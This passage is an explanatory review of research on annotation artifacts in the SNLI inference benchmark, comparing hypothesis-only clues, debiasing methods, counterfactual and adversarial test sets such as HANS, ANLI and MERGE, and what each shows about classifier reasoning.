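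*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) tested InferSent and BERT on the full Hard subset. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-4o on samples of 285 Hard and 276 Easy pairs. The Easy scores below for InferSent and BERT are calculated from the weighted average.

| Classifier | Full test set | Hard | Easy |
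|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.2% | 68.9% | about 92% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 80.5% | about 95% |
| RoBERTa (samples) | not given | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o (samples) | not given | 85.6% | 96.3% |

BERT beats InferSent by 11.6 points on Hard pairs but only by about 4 on Easy ones. Hard pairs make up only a third of the test pairs but account for 3.8 of the 6.3 points BERT gains overall. If pretrained networks scored higher mainly because they learned the clues better, we would expect most of the gain to come from the Easy pairs.

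GPT-4o was only prompted, with no fine-tuning on SNLI for this test, but it still scored 10.7 points lower on the Hard sample than on the Easy one. It may have learned some of the clues from copies of SNLI in its pretraining text, but it seems more likely that the Hard pairs are simply harder or more doubtful. If GPT-4o's gap roughly measures difficulty, the clues would account for only about 5 points of RoBERTa's 15.8-point gap. This estimate is very rough, since each Hard score has a margin of error of about 4 points. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may have a smaller gap.

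### Keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested more directly whether classifiers depend on the clues. They took SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one pair, the original premise has a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment.

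They wrote 50 such pairs for each of the six possible changes of label. A RoBERTa network trained on ordinary SNLI pairs had the following accuracy on them:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

RoBERTa's average is 73%. A fastText classifier that received both sentences scored only 16%, so the new premises had no obvious words that gave the answer away. One of the two researchers wrote the new premises, and the other labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their kappa was 0.78, which means they agreed on about 85% of pairs, given three equally common labels. RoBERTa's average is not far below that.

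The exception is the change from neutral to entailment. With only 50 pairs, the true rate could be 14 points higher or lower than 42%, but it is clearly worse than the rest. Neutral hypotheses typically add a detail, such as a purpose, and RoBERTa may have kept treating that detail as unsupported after the premise supplied it. The second half of the paper's title is therefore too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more carefully that a high hypothesis-only score shows only that a full classifier might be ignoring the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tests more tasks and includes models that learn from examples in a prompt. It finds that some models trained on full inputs do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

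Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise in their samples with the uninformative sentence "Something is happening" and counted how often a classifier still gave the original label. RoBERTa did so for 51.4% of the Easy pairs and 28.1% of the Hard ones. If its answers did not depend on the premises, it would have kept its original scores of 98.9% and 83.1%. The 23-point gap between the two samples shows that RoBERTa has learned some of the clues and uses them when the premise is uninformative. The clues could still have little effect on its answers when the premise is informative.

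### Asking for a reason as well as a label

Guessing the correct reason for a label is much harder than guessing the label itself, since there are only three labels. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 online workers explain the labels of the SNLI pairs. In one contradiction, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away "empty-handed". The worker explained that someone who holds a stick is using their hands.

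Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, then graded its first 100 test explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones. The explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. The same kind of encoder, trained to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, got 66 of those 100 labels right. Clues in the hypothesis that are enough to predict the label are therefore rarely enough to explain it, because an explanation usually has to mention something in the premise.

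A version of InferSent that received both sentences got 80 of the 100 labels right. About 28 (34.68%) of its explanations for those 80 pairs were correct. Access to the premise added 14 correct labels but about quadrupled the number of correct explanations.

The other 52 correct labels were not necessarily lucky guesses, because one part of the joint system chooses the label and another writes the explanation. Camburu and colleagues had also picked the version with the best label accuracy. They built a second system that writes the explanation first and derives the label from the explanation alone. When this system used attention to the words of both sentences, 64.27% of its explanations were correct and its label accuracy was 81.71%, compared with 83.96% for the joint system.

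In this second system, the label does depend on the explanation. But the wording of an explanation often reveals which label it supports, and a classifier given only the human explanations predicts 96.83% of the labels correctly. The system could therefore, in effect, choose a label from the clues and then generate an explanation to match. A correct explanation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

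### Training a classifier to rely on the clues less

Debiasing discourages a classifier from using the clues, and the resulting drop in accuracy is another measure of how much the classifier depended on them.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each training pair a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}$$

where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to the gold label $y$ of hypothesis $h$. Suppose 100 hypotheses share a clue, and 90 of them are contradictions, 5 neutral and 5 entailments. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each of the others 1/0.05, so every label has a total weight of 100 and the clue no longer predicts anything. In practice, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce enormous weights, so Zhang and colleagues used a smoothed version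 of the formula.

The **product of experts** does something similar during training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a classifier that uses only the clues. They then train the main classifier on the normalised product of the two sets of probabilities:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{b_i\, p_i}{\sum_k b_k\, p_k}$$

Here $b_i$ is the probability that the clue-based classifier gives to label $i$, and $p_i$ is the main classifier's. After training, they use only the main classifier.

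Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the main classifier is still unsure:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue-based classifier, $b$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main classifier, $p$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product, $b \times p$ | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.360 |
| After dividing by the total, $\hat p$ | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.923 |

During training, the size of the gradient on the gold label's score is proportional to one minus the label's probability. If the gold label is contradiction, this is 1 − 0.923 = 0.077, compared with 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for the main classifier alone. The main classifier therefore learns little from a pair whose label the clue already predicts. If the gold label is entailment, the value is 0.962 instead of 0.70, so the main classifier learns more from a pair on which the clue is misleading.

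Zhang and colleagues applied their weights to DIIN. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a product of experts with a hypothesis-only classifier for the other two networks:

| Network | Full, ordinary | Full, debiased | Hard, ordinary | Hard, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN | 87.0% | 83.6% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| InferSent | 84.2% | 80.4% | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 90.1% | 80.5% | 82.2% |

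The two older networks lose almost 4 points overall, because their losses on Easy pairs outweigh their gains on Hard ones. BERT loses only 0.4 points, which is probably the best sign that most of its accuracy doesn't depend on the clues, although it may still use clues that the hypothesis-only classifier missed.

The gains on the Hard subset are less convincing than they look, because a classifier can improve there by treating clues as evidence for the opposite label. The product of experts sometimes encourages this. Its justification assumes that, among pairs with the same label, a clue is unrelated to the rest of the pair. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding two artificial tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses, one that usually matched the label and one that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the main classifier assigned an average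 probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, well below the correct 33%. A variant that learns how far to trust the clue-based classifier on each pair assigned 34.5%.

Tests on other datasets help check this. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other sets. The product of experts raised accuracy on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, and lowered it slightly on two from MultiNLI, which has many of the same clues as SNLI. The researchers chose the strength of the debiasing separately for each dataset, which favours the method a little. Even so, just reversing SNLI's clues would hardly have helped on so many kinds of data.

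### The 2026 study of ELECTRA-small

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, debiased ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network with 14 million parameters. Its accuracy on SNLI was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% after ordinary training, or about 20 fewer test pairs classified correctly. Its agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

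The method gives each training pair a weight of roughly $1/c^{1.5}$, where $c$ is the probability that the hypothesis-only classifier assigns to its top label, whether or not that label is correct. It doesn't multiply probabilities, despite the title. A pair with a strong but misleading clue therefore gets a low weight, even though such pairs are the ones that could train a network not to rely on the clue. Clark and colleagues had tested a simpler weight, one minus the probability of the correct label, which doesn't have this problem.

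The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only classifier whenever the hypothesis-only classifier was right, so lower agreement isn't always better. The level of agreement to expect depends on the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy, which Mathew gives as 57.7% in the text and 45.80% in the table of results. If all the figures refer to the same test pairs, 57.7% is inconsistent with the others, because two classifiers with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of pairs, which is more than the reported agreement of 45.00%.

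If 45.80% is correct, a full classifier whose mistakes had nothing to do with the clues would agree on about 44% of pairs, and agreement above that level fell from about 6 points to about 1. That would be a substantial reduction, but it is measured against a classifier that finds far fewer clues than fastText, which scores 67%. Mathew gives no score for the Hard subset. On 150 test pairs with a negation and many shared words, the debiased network scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. The study therefore adds little to the BERT result beyond showing that reweighting a small network need not reduce its accuracy much.

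### Generated counterfactuals

Debiasing by weights can only use the pairs already in SNLI, and almost no hypothesis with "nobody" is an entailment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to write the missing examples. The model received SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained strong clues and changed each premise as little as possible to produce a different label. In one example, it changed the location of two boys on a trampoline to indoors, which turned "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the results, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

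The test set has 468 original pairs and an edited version of each. The main measure, consistency, is how often a classifier labels both versions correctly. A hypothesis-only classifier has to score 0%, because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. ELECTRA-small had the following scores:

| Training | Original SNLI pairs | Test set with edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
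| Then edited pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with other SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The figures in the first row would fit a network that got nearly all the originals and about 64% of the edited versions right. The 64% is a little worse than RoBERTa's 73% on Srikanth and Rudinger's handwritten premises, but ELECTRA-small is a much smaller network, and Román Jaimes chose the pairs with the strongest clues. Even on those pairs, ELECTRA-small changed its answer correctly more often than not.

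Further training on the edited pairs raised consistency by 17.5 points. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, randomly selected again for each pass through the data, accuracy on SNLI fell by only one point. Some of the gain may be specific to this test, because the same program produced the training and test edits and never produced a neutral pair. The network could have improved its score by learning that pairs with edited premises are never neutral, without using the premise any better.

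### Replacing the premise with a picture

All these methods start with a classifier trained on SNLI's labels. Ignatev and colleagues tried to avoid the clues by not training on the labels. An image generator, such as DALL-E 3, draws the scene the premise describes, and a second program compares the picture with the hypothesis.

They tested two ways of comparing them. In the first, a program called BLIP measures how well each of a premise's three hypotheses matches the picture. The best match counts as entailment, the worst as contradiction and the one in between as neutral. This relies on SNLI's habit of having one hypothesis of each kind per premise, so it would not work on a single pair. In the second, GPT-4o looks at the picture and chooses the labels itself. The last two columns below have the results when the picture shows only that "Something is happening":

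| Method | Easy | Hard | Easy, empty premise | Hard, empty premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text | 98.9% | 83.1% | 51.4% | 28.1% |
| Picture and BLIP | 70.3% | 69.1% | 42.0% | 29.8% |
| Picture and GPT-4o | 90.6% | 74.7% | 45.5% | 37.0% |

BLIP scores almost equally well on the Easy and Hard samples, but it is much less accurate than RoBERTa even on Hard pairs. When the premise is empty, the gap between Easy and Hard scores is 8.5 points for GPT-4o and 23.3 for RoBERTa, which suggests that GPT-4o relies less on the clues. With the real premises, however, the gaps are almost the same, at 15.9 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for RoBERTa. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much a classifier depends on the clues.

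Neutral pairs cause most of the errors. GPT-4o labelled only 42.8% of the neutral Hard pairs correctly from DALL-E's pictures, compared with 93.1% of the contradictions. For a premise about three men standing on grass by the water, the hypothesis "The three men are by the lake" is neutral because the caption doesn't specify the kind of water, but a picture has to show a lake, a river or the sea. Ignatev and colleagues hoped that five pictures per premise would differ in such details, but the generator usually produced the same kind of scene each time.

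## Whether accuracy survives when the examples change

SNLI's test pairs come from the same photo collection, the same writing task and the same pool of workers as its training pairs. A classifier could therefore reach 93% by learning something that holds only under those conditions. Researchers have changed the conditions in three ways, and failure means something different in each case:

- Altering an SNLI pair keeps the scene and most of the words. If a classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong, its first answer probably didn't depend on the part that changed.
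- Drawing pairs from other text brings in new vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. A classifier that fails on telephone calls may still make genuine inferences about captions.
- Writing pairs to defeat a model produces failure by design. It proves that the model has weaknesses, but not how often they matter, because people keep only the pairs that worked.

### One changed word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". The second sentence contradicts the first if we assume, as SNLI's annotators did, that a caption mentions whatever is important. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment. Every replacement word occurred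 in SNLI's training data, so no network could fail merely because a word was new.

Three workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. By the measure that gives people 87.7% on SNLI's test set, they score 94.1% on these, so the new pairs are easier for people. For most of the networks they were much harder:

| Network | SNLI test set | One word changed | One word changed, after adding MultiNLI to training |
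|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | not tested |

The residual encoder is a stack of LSTMs that turns each sentence into one vector. Comparing the sentences word by word, as ESIM does, made little difference on this test. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports 65.6% for InferSent, which also turns each sentence into one vector, and ESIM has the same score.

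Because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every network in the table, and Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test. The set mostly measures how often a network detects a contradiction caused by a single changed word. ESIM was right on 99.7% of the pairs with synonyms, where the shared words already suggest entailment, but on only 25.4% of those that swapped one country for another and 3.3% of those that swapped planets.

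ESIM got 96.1% of the colour examples right, apparently because colours occur often in SNLI. When a pair of words had never appeared on opposite sides of a training contradiction, ESIM was right 40.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 70.6% for pairs with one to four such examples and 91.4% for pairs with five to nine. So ESIM learned facts such as "red excludes blue" one pair at a time, and word vectors alone didn't supply them. Decomposable attention, which keeps its word vectors fixed, did worst on the contradicting words with the most similar vectors.

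Pretraining seems to have fixed much of this. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used a related stress test in which MultiNLI pairs contain antonyms. InferSent had scored 14.4% and 10.2% on the test's two parts. RoBERTa, with some tuning on the test's development data, scored 81.6% and 77.2%. Scores rose less on a stress test of negation, from about 48% to 62%.

### Rewritten premises and hypotheses

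A program that swaps single words can make only a few kinds of change. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers $0.65 per revision to rewrite SNLI pairs by hand. The workers edited only the premise or only the hypothesis, without unnecessary changes, so that a different label applied. They did this for both of the other labels, so each original pair has two versions with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis.

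For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. One worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which makes the pair neutral. Three other workers checked each new pair. Kaushik and colleagues decided the cases where the checkers disagreed, and discarded about 9% of the data.

| BERT's training data | Original pairs | New premise | New hypothesis |
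|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 SNLI pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 SNLI pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, about 6,600 of them edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

BERT did use the premise, even though its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when the premises changed. A classifier that kept its original answer whenever the premise changed would get both new versions wrong if that answer had been right, and one of the two right if it had been wrong. With 90.4% accuracy on the originals, it would score about 5% on the new versions. The same reasoning predicts 15.5% for a hypothesis-only classifier that is right on 69.0% of the originals, and Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%. BERT therefore changed its answer correctly about half the time.

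Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. In one edit, a woman cutting something with scissors becomes a woman "reading something about scissors", and the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool" is then labeled a contradiction, though neutral seems just as defensible.

Training on edited pairs helped BERT most on new premises, where it was weakest. With the same number of training pairs, its accuracy rose 20 points there and fell 4.3 points on the originals. The kind of network matters too. RoBERTa, trained without edited pairs, scored 73% on the handwritten premises in the 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger. That study used different pairs, so the score is only roughly comparable with BERT's.

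### Twenty versions of the same inference

For *MERGE*, released in October 2025, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze changed a word that occurs in both sentences, so that the label stays the same. One original pair, or seed, has the premise "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" and the hypothesis "A yellow dog is running outdoors". Replacing "yellow" with "teenage" in both gives a slightly odd pair, but the inference from the field to the outdoors is the same. They produced such variants automatically:

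1. Several pretrained networks that fill in hidden words, such as BERT and RoBERTa, each proposed 200 replacements for a shared noun, verb or adjective.
2. A program kept a replacement only if it was the same part of speech, did not already occur in the sentence, and was at least as probable in its position as the original word.
3. The replacement had to pass these checks in both sentences.
4. Seeds with at least 20 variants for a class of word stayed in the test. The program drew 20 of the variants at random and repeated the draw ten times.

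This left 2,222 seeds from SNLI's test set. In a final check of 100 SNLI variants, one of the researchers rated 91 as good and found none in which the reasoning had changed.

The main measure is seed-variant accuracy. A seed counts as correct only if the network labels at least a share $t$ of its variants correctly. With $S$ seeds, and $k_s$ correct answers among the 20 variants of seed $s$,

$$\text{SV}(t) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{k_s}{20}\ge t\right]$$

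where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a network labels 13 of the 20 variants of the dog pair correctly, or 65%. The seed then counts as correct at a threshold of 60%, which requires 12 correct variants, but not at 70%, which requires 14. Ordinary accuracy would simply record 13 correct answers and 7 wrong ones.

Zgreabăn and colleagues tested 17 fine-tuned networks and two prompted language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b. Ordinary accuracy on the variants was close to accuracy on the seeds. But most models matched their seed accuracy only up to a threshold of about 50%, and their scores were significantly lower at thresholds of 60% and above. *MERGE* concludes that the models generalise poorly.

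That conclusion goes further than the 50% figure allows. A seed with $k$ correct variants counts as correct at exactly $k$ of the 20 possible thresholds (5%, 10% and so on up to 100%). The average of the seed-variant scores over all thresholds is therefore the ordinary accuracy on the variants. If that equals the seed accuracy, the seed-variant score has to be above it at some thresholds and below it at others, unless every seed has all of its variants right or all of them wrong. A crossing near the middle is unsurprising, and it says little about how consistent a model is. Here are two invented networks, each with 90% accuracy on 100 seeds:

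| | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds with all 20 variants right | 89 | 80 |
| Seeds with 10 variants right | 2 | 20 |
| Seeds with no variants right | 9 | 0 |
| Ordinary accuracy on variants | 90% | 90% |
| Seed-variant accuracy up to a threshold of 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Seed-variant accuracy above 50% | 89% | 80% |

Both networks keep their 90% score only up to a threshold of 50%, but X gives mixed answers on two seeds and Y on twenty. The size of the drop at high thresholds is therefore more informative than the point where the score falls below 90%. The drop was especially steep for the two prompted models.

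More encouragingly, the study found that when a model labelled a seed correctly, it also labelled 97% of that seed's variants correctly. Even this doesn't guarantee high scores at strict thresholds. If errors were random and independent, a reader who was right 97% of the time would get all 20 variants right for only about 54% of seeds. People make mistakes too, but nobody took this test, so it isn't clear what a good score would be.

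The replacements leave most of the clues in the hypothesis intact. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 57% on the SNLI variants, so the full models' errors can't come simply from losing those clues. A model could also pass this test partly by using them.

### Splitting a hypothesis into separate facts

*NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) tests consistency in another way, by breaking the hypothesis into parts. In one SNLI example, the premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee". A language model split the hypothesis into short statements, called atoms. The premise entails that there are two people and that people are climbing a tree. It leaves open whether they are brothers and whether they want a Frisbee.

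A model's label for the whole pair should fit its labels for the atoms:

- If it chooses entailment, the premise must entail every atom.
- If it chooses contradiction, the premise must contradict at least one atom.
- If it chooses neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

Srikanth and Rudinger applied these rules to 1,000 SNLI test pairs. They gave each language model 12 solved examples and ignored any atom that the model did not classify as following from the hypothesis.

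| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Consistent with its atoms | Consistent when the whole label was wrong | Accuracy of labels derived from the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 46.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
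| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 46.9% | 74.9% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had similar accuracy, but GPT-4o was inconsistent less often. Every model was inconsistent on at least 12% of the pairs, so a model can label a pair correctly and still get some of its atoms wrong. But when the pair's label is wrong, inconsistency can be a good sign, because the model may have labelled every atom correctly and made a mistake only on the pair as a whole.

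The rules are a little too strict for SNLI. Annotators accept details that are very likely but not certain, and two such details can each seem definite when their combination does not. A careful person could then label every atom entailed and the whole hypothesis neutral. Some atoms were also hard to interpret, such as "The thing people are trying to get is down". Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the inconsistency is due to model error.

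### From captions to other text

SNLI pairs still describe photographs after they are altered, whereas MultiNLI pairs come from ten kinds of speech and writing. ESIM scored 72.3% on MultiNLI after training on MultiNLI alone and 72.4% after training on SNLI as well. Williams and colleagues reported 86.7% for the same architecture on SNLI. Less reliable labels can't explain the 14-point gap, because annotators agree almost as often on MultiNLI as on SNLI.

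The 72.4% shows that MultiNLI is harder, but not how well a classifier handles unfamiliar text. To test that, Williams and colleagues left five of the ten kinds of text out of the training set. ESIM scored 72.1% on those five, almost the same as on the familiar ones.

ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored only 60.7% on SNLI's caption-based pairs, although SNLI is the easier corpus for a network trained on it. Adding SNLI pairs to the training data raised the score to 79.7%. SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same photograph may partly explain the low initial score, since unfamiliar kinds of text within MultiNLI reduced accuracy very little. The same convention probably contributed to the first LSTM's failure on SICK.

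Pretrained networks transfer much better. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ANLI, whose premises are passages from Wikipedia, news, fiction and other sources. It scored 83.5% on SNLI, compared with 92.6% when its training data included SNLI. A hypothesis-only version trained on ANLI scored 47.0% on SNLI, so the two corpora share some clues, but not nearly enough to explain 83.5%. This is some of the best evidence that a classifier can get most SNLI pairs right without learning patterns specific to SNLI. The nine-point gap could come from those patterns, from the labelling conventions or from training on captions.

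### When shared words mislead

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks had learned to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words as the original premise.

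They built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs each. In half of the pairs the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. Besides reordered words, HANS covers two special cases of the rule:

- The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but doesn't entail it.
- The hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail that the artist slept.

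HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Decomposable attention, ESIM, SPINN and BERT were nearly always right when the rule gave the correct label. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT scored 49% when the hypothesis was a clause that followed "if" or a similar word in the premise, but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

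Online workers found HANS fairly hard too, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes don't come from the rule the models follow.

The networks were trained on MultiNLI, so the result applies to SNLI only indirectly. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Training on SNLI probably encourages the rule too, because SNLI pairs that share many words are rarely contradictions.

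McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the networks. When they added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates, about 8% the size of MultiNLI's training set, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. The improvement carried over only partly to sentence types they had withheld. When the only passive sentences in the added data were non-entailed, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

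### Pairs written to fool a model

For ANLI, Nie and colleagues asked people to look for a model's weaknesses directly:

1. A worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probabilities it gave.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
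4. If the model was wrong, two other workers checked the pair, and a third decided if they disagreed.

In one pair, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which are used for hand-to-hand fighting, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis says that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged fighting. The model predicted entailment, but the correct label is contradiction.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. They built the test sets only from confirmed errors. The last two columns below give the accuracy of RoBERTa after training on all three rounds and on other inference data:

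| Round | Model under attack | Hypotheses that fooled it | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | several copies of RoBERTa | 8.1% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | several copies of RoBERTa | 8.6% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher with the premise than without it, which is within the margin of error for about 1,000 pairs. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test pairs rather than poor training data, since RoBERTa did well on SNLI and MultiNLI after training on ANLI alone. Hypotheses written to fool a model still contained clues to the label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than chance on ANLI, so the old clues no longer worked, but it scored well above chance after training on ANLI.

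Scores have since risen, though unevenly. The six models Madaan and colleagues tested in 2024 all scored below 70% on round 3 of ANLI, the hardest round. GPT-4o has since reached 71.4% on ANLI, and even the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, once fine-tuned, clearly beats RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. According to Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3 was the only major language model up to 2024 whose release included an inference score.

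### What failure on a hostile test can show

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that existing tests are flawed and that high-scoring models fail at simple things, but they object to fixing this by choosing examples that a model gets wrong. Doing so guarantees a low score; in the extreme case, any imperfect model would score zero on a test made up only of its own mistakes. It also leaves out skills the model already has, so the test no longer covers the task.

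In round 2 of ANLI, people who were trying to fool the model succeeded with about one hypothesis in twelve. The test set contains only those successes, so the model may still have been right about most of what people wrote, even with a test score of 48.9%.

Bowman and Dahl also warn that models can score higher on such tests by being different from the one under attack, whether or not they are better. With the same training data, RoBERTa beat another pretrained network, XLNet, by 6.2 points on round 1, when the workers were attacking BERT. It fell 1.8 and 3.9 points behind XLNet on rounds 2 and 3, when the workers were attacking RoBERTa. On SNLI, RoBERTa was slightly ahead.

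The objection applies less to HANS and the one-word substitutions. McCoy et al. and Glockner et al. decided what inference a pair should require and wrote pairs to match, without selecting the ones that models got wrong. Bowman and Dahl themselves cite HANS as evidence of real failings. They also propose that a clear gain on a valid test should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. By that standard, errors on altered captions, but not on Wikipedia passages, count against SNLI as a measure of inference.

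Zgreabăn and colleagues designed their test to answer Bowman and Dahl. They replaced words with others to which language models assign a high probability, keeping the grammar, the shared words and most of the clues in place. They did not select the variants for difficulty, so an error on one is hard to attribute to examples being chosen to make models fail.

Other explanations remain possible. Nine of the 100 SNLI variants in the final check were not rated good, and even some of the good ones, such as the "teenage dog", are sentences that few people would write. Each variant also keeps its seed's label, so a doubtful label on one seed produces twenty doubtful labels. All the fine-tuned networks failed on 16 of the SNLI seeds. In one pair the study discusses, two people are signing copies of books, and the hypothesis says that the books are "their latest novel". Only three of the five original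 annotators had judged this an entailment. The test also covers less than a quarter of SNLI's test pairs, and about half of its seeds are entailments.

*MERGE* answers the complaint about disruptive data fairly well, but its results are more favourable to the models than its conclusion suggests. Ordinary accuracy hardly falls under mild changes. The large drops came when a change reversed the label but left most of the words in place, as in the edited premises and in HANS, where a classifier has to notice exactly what changed.
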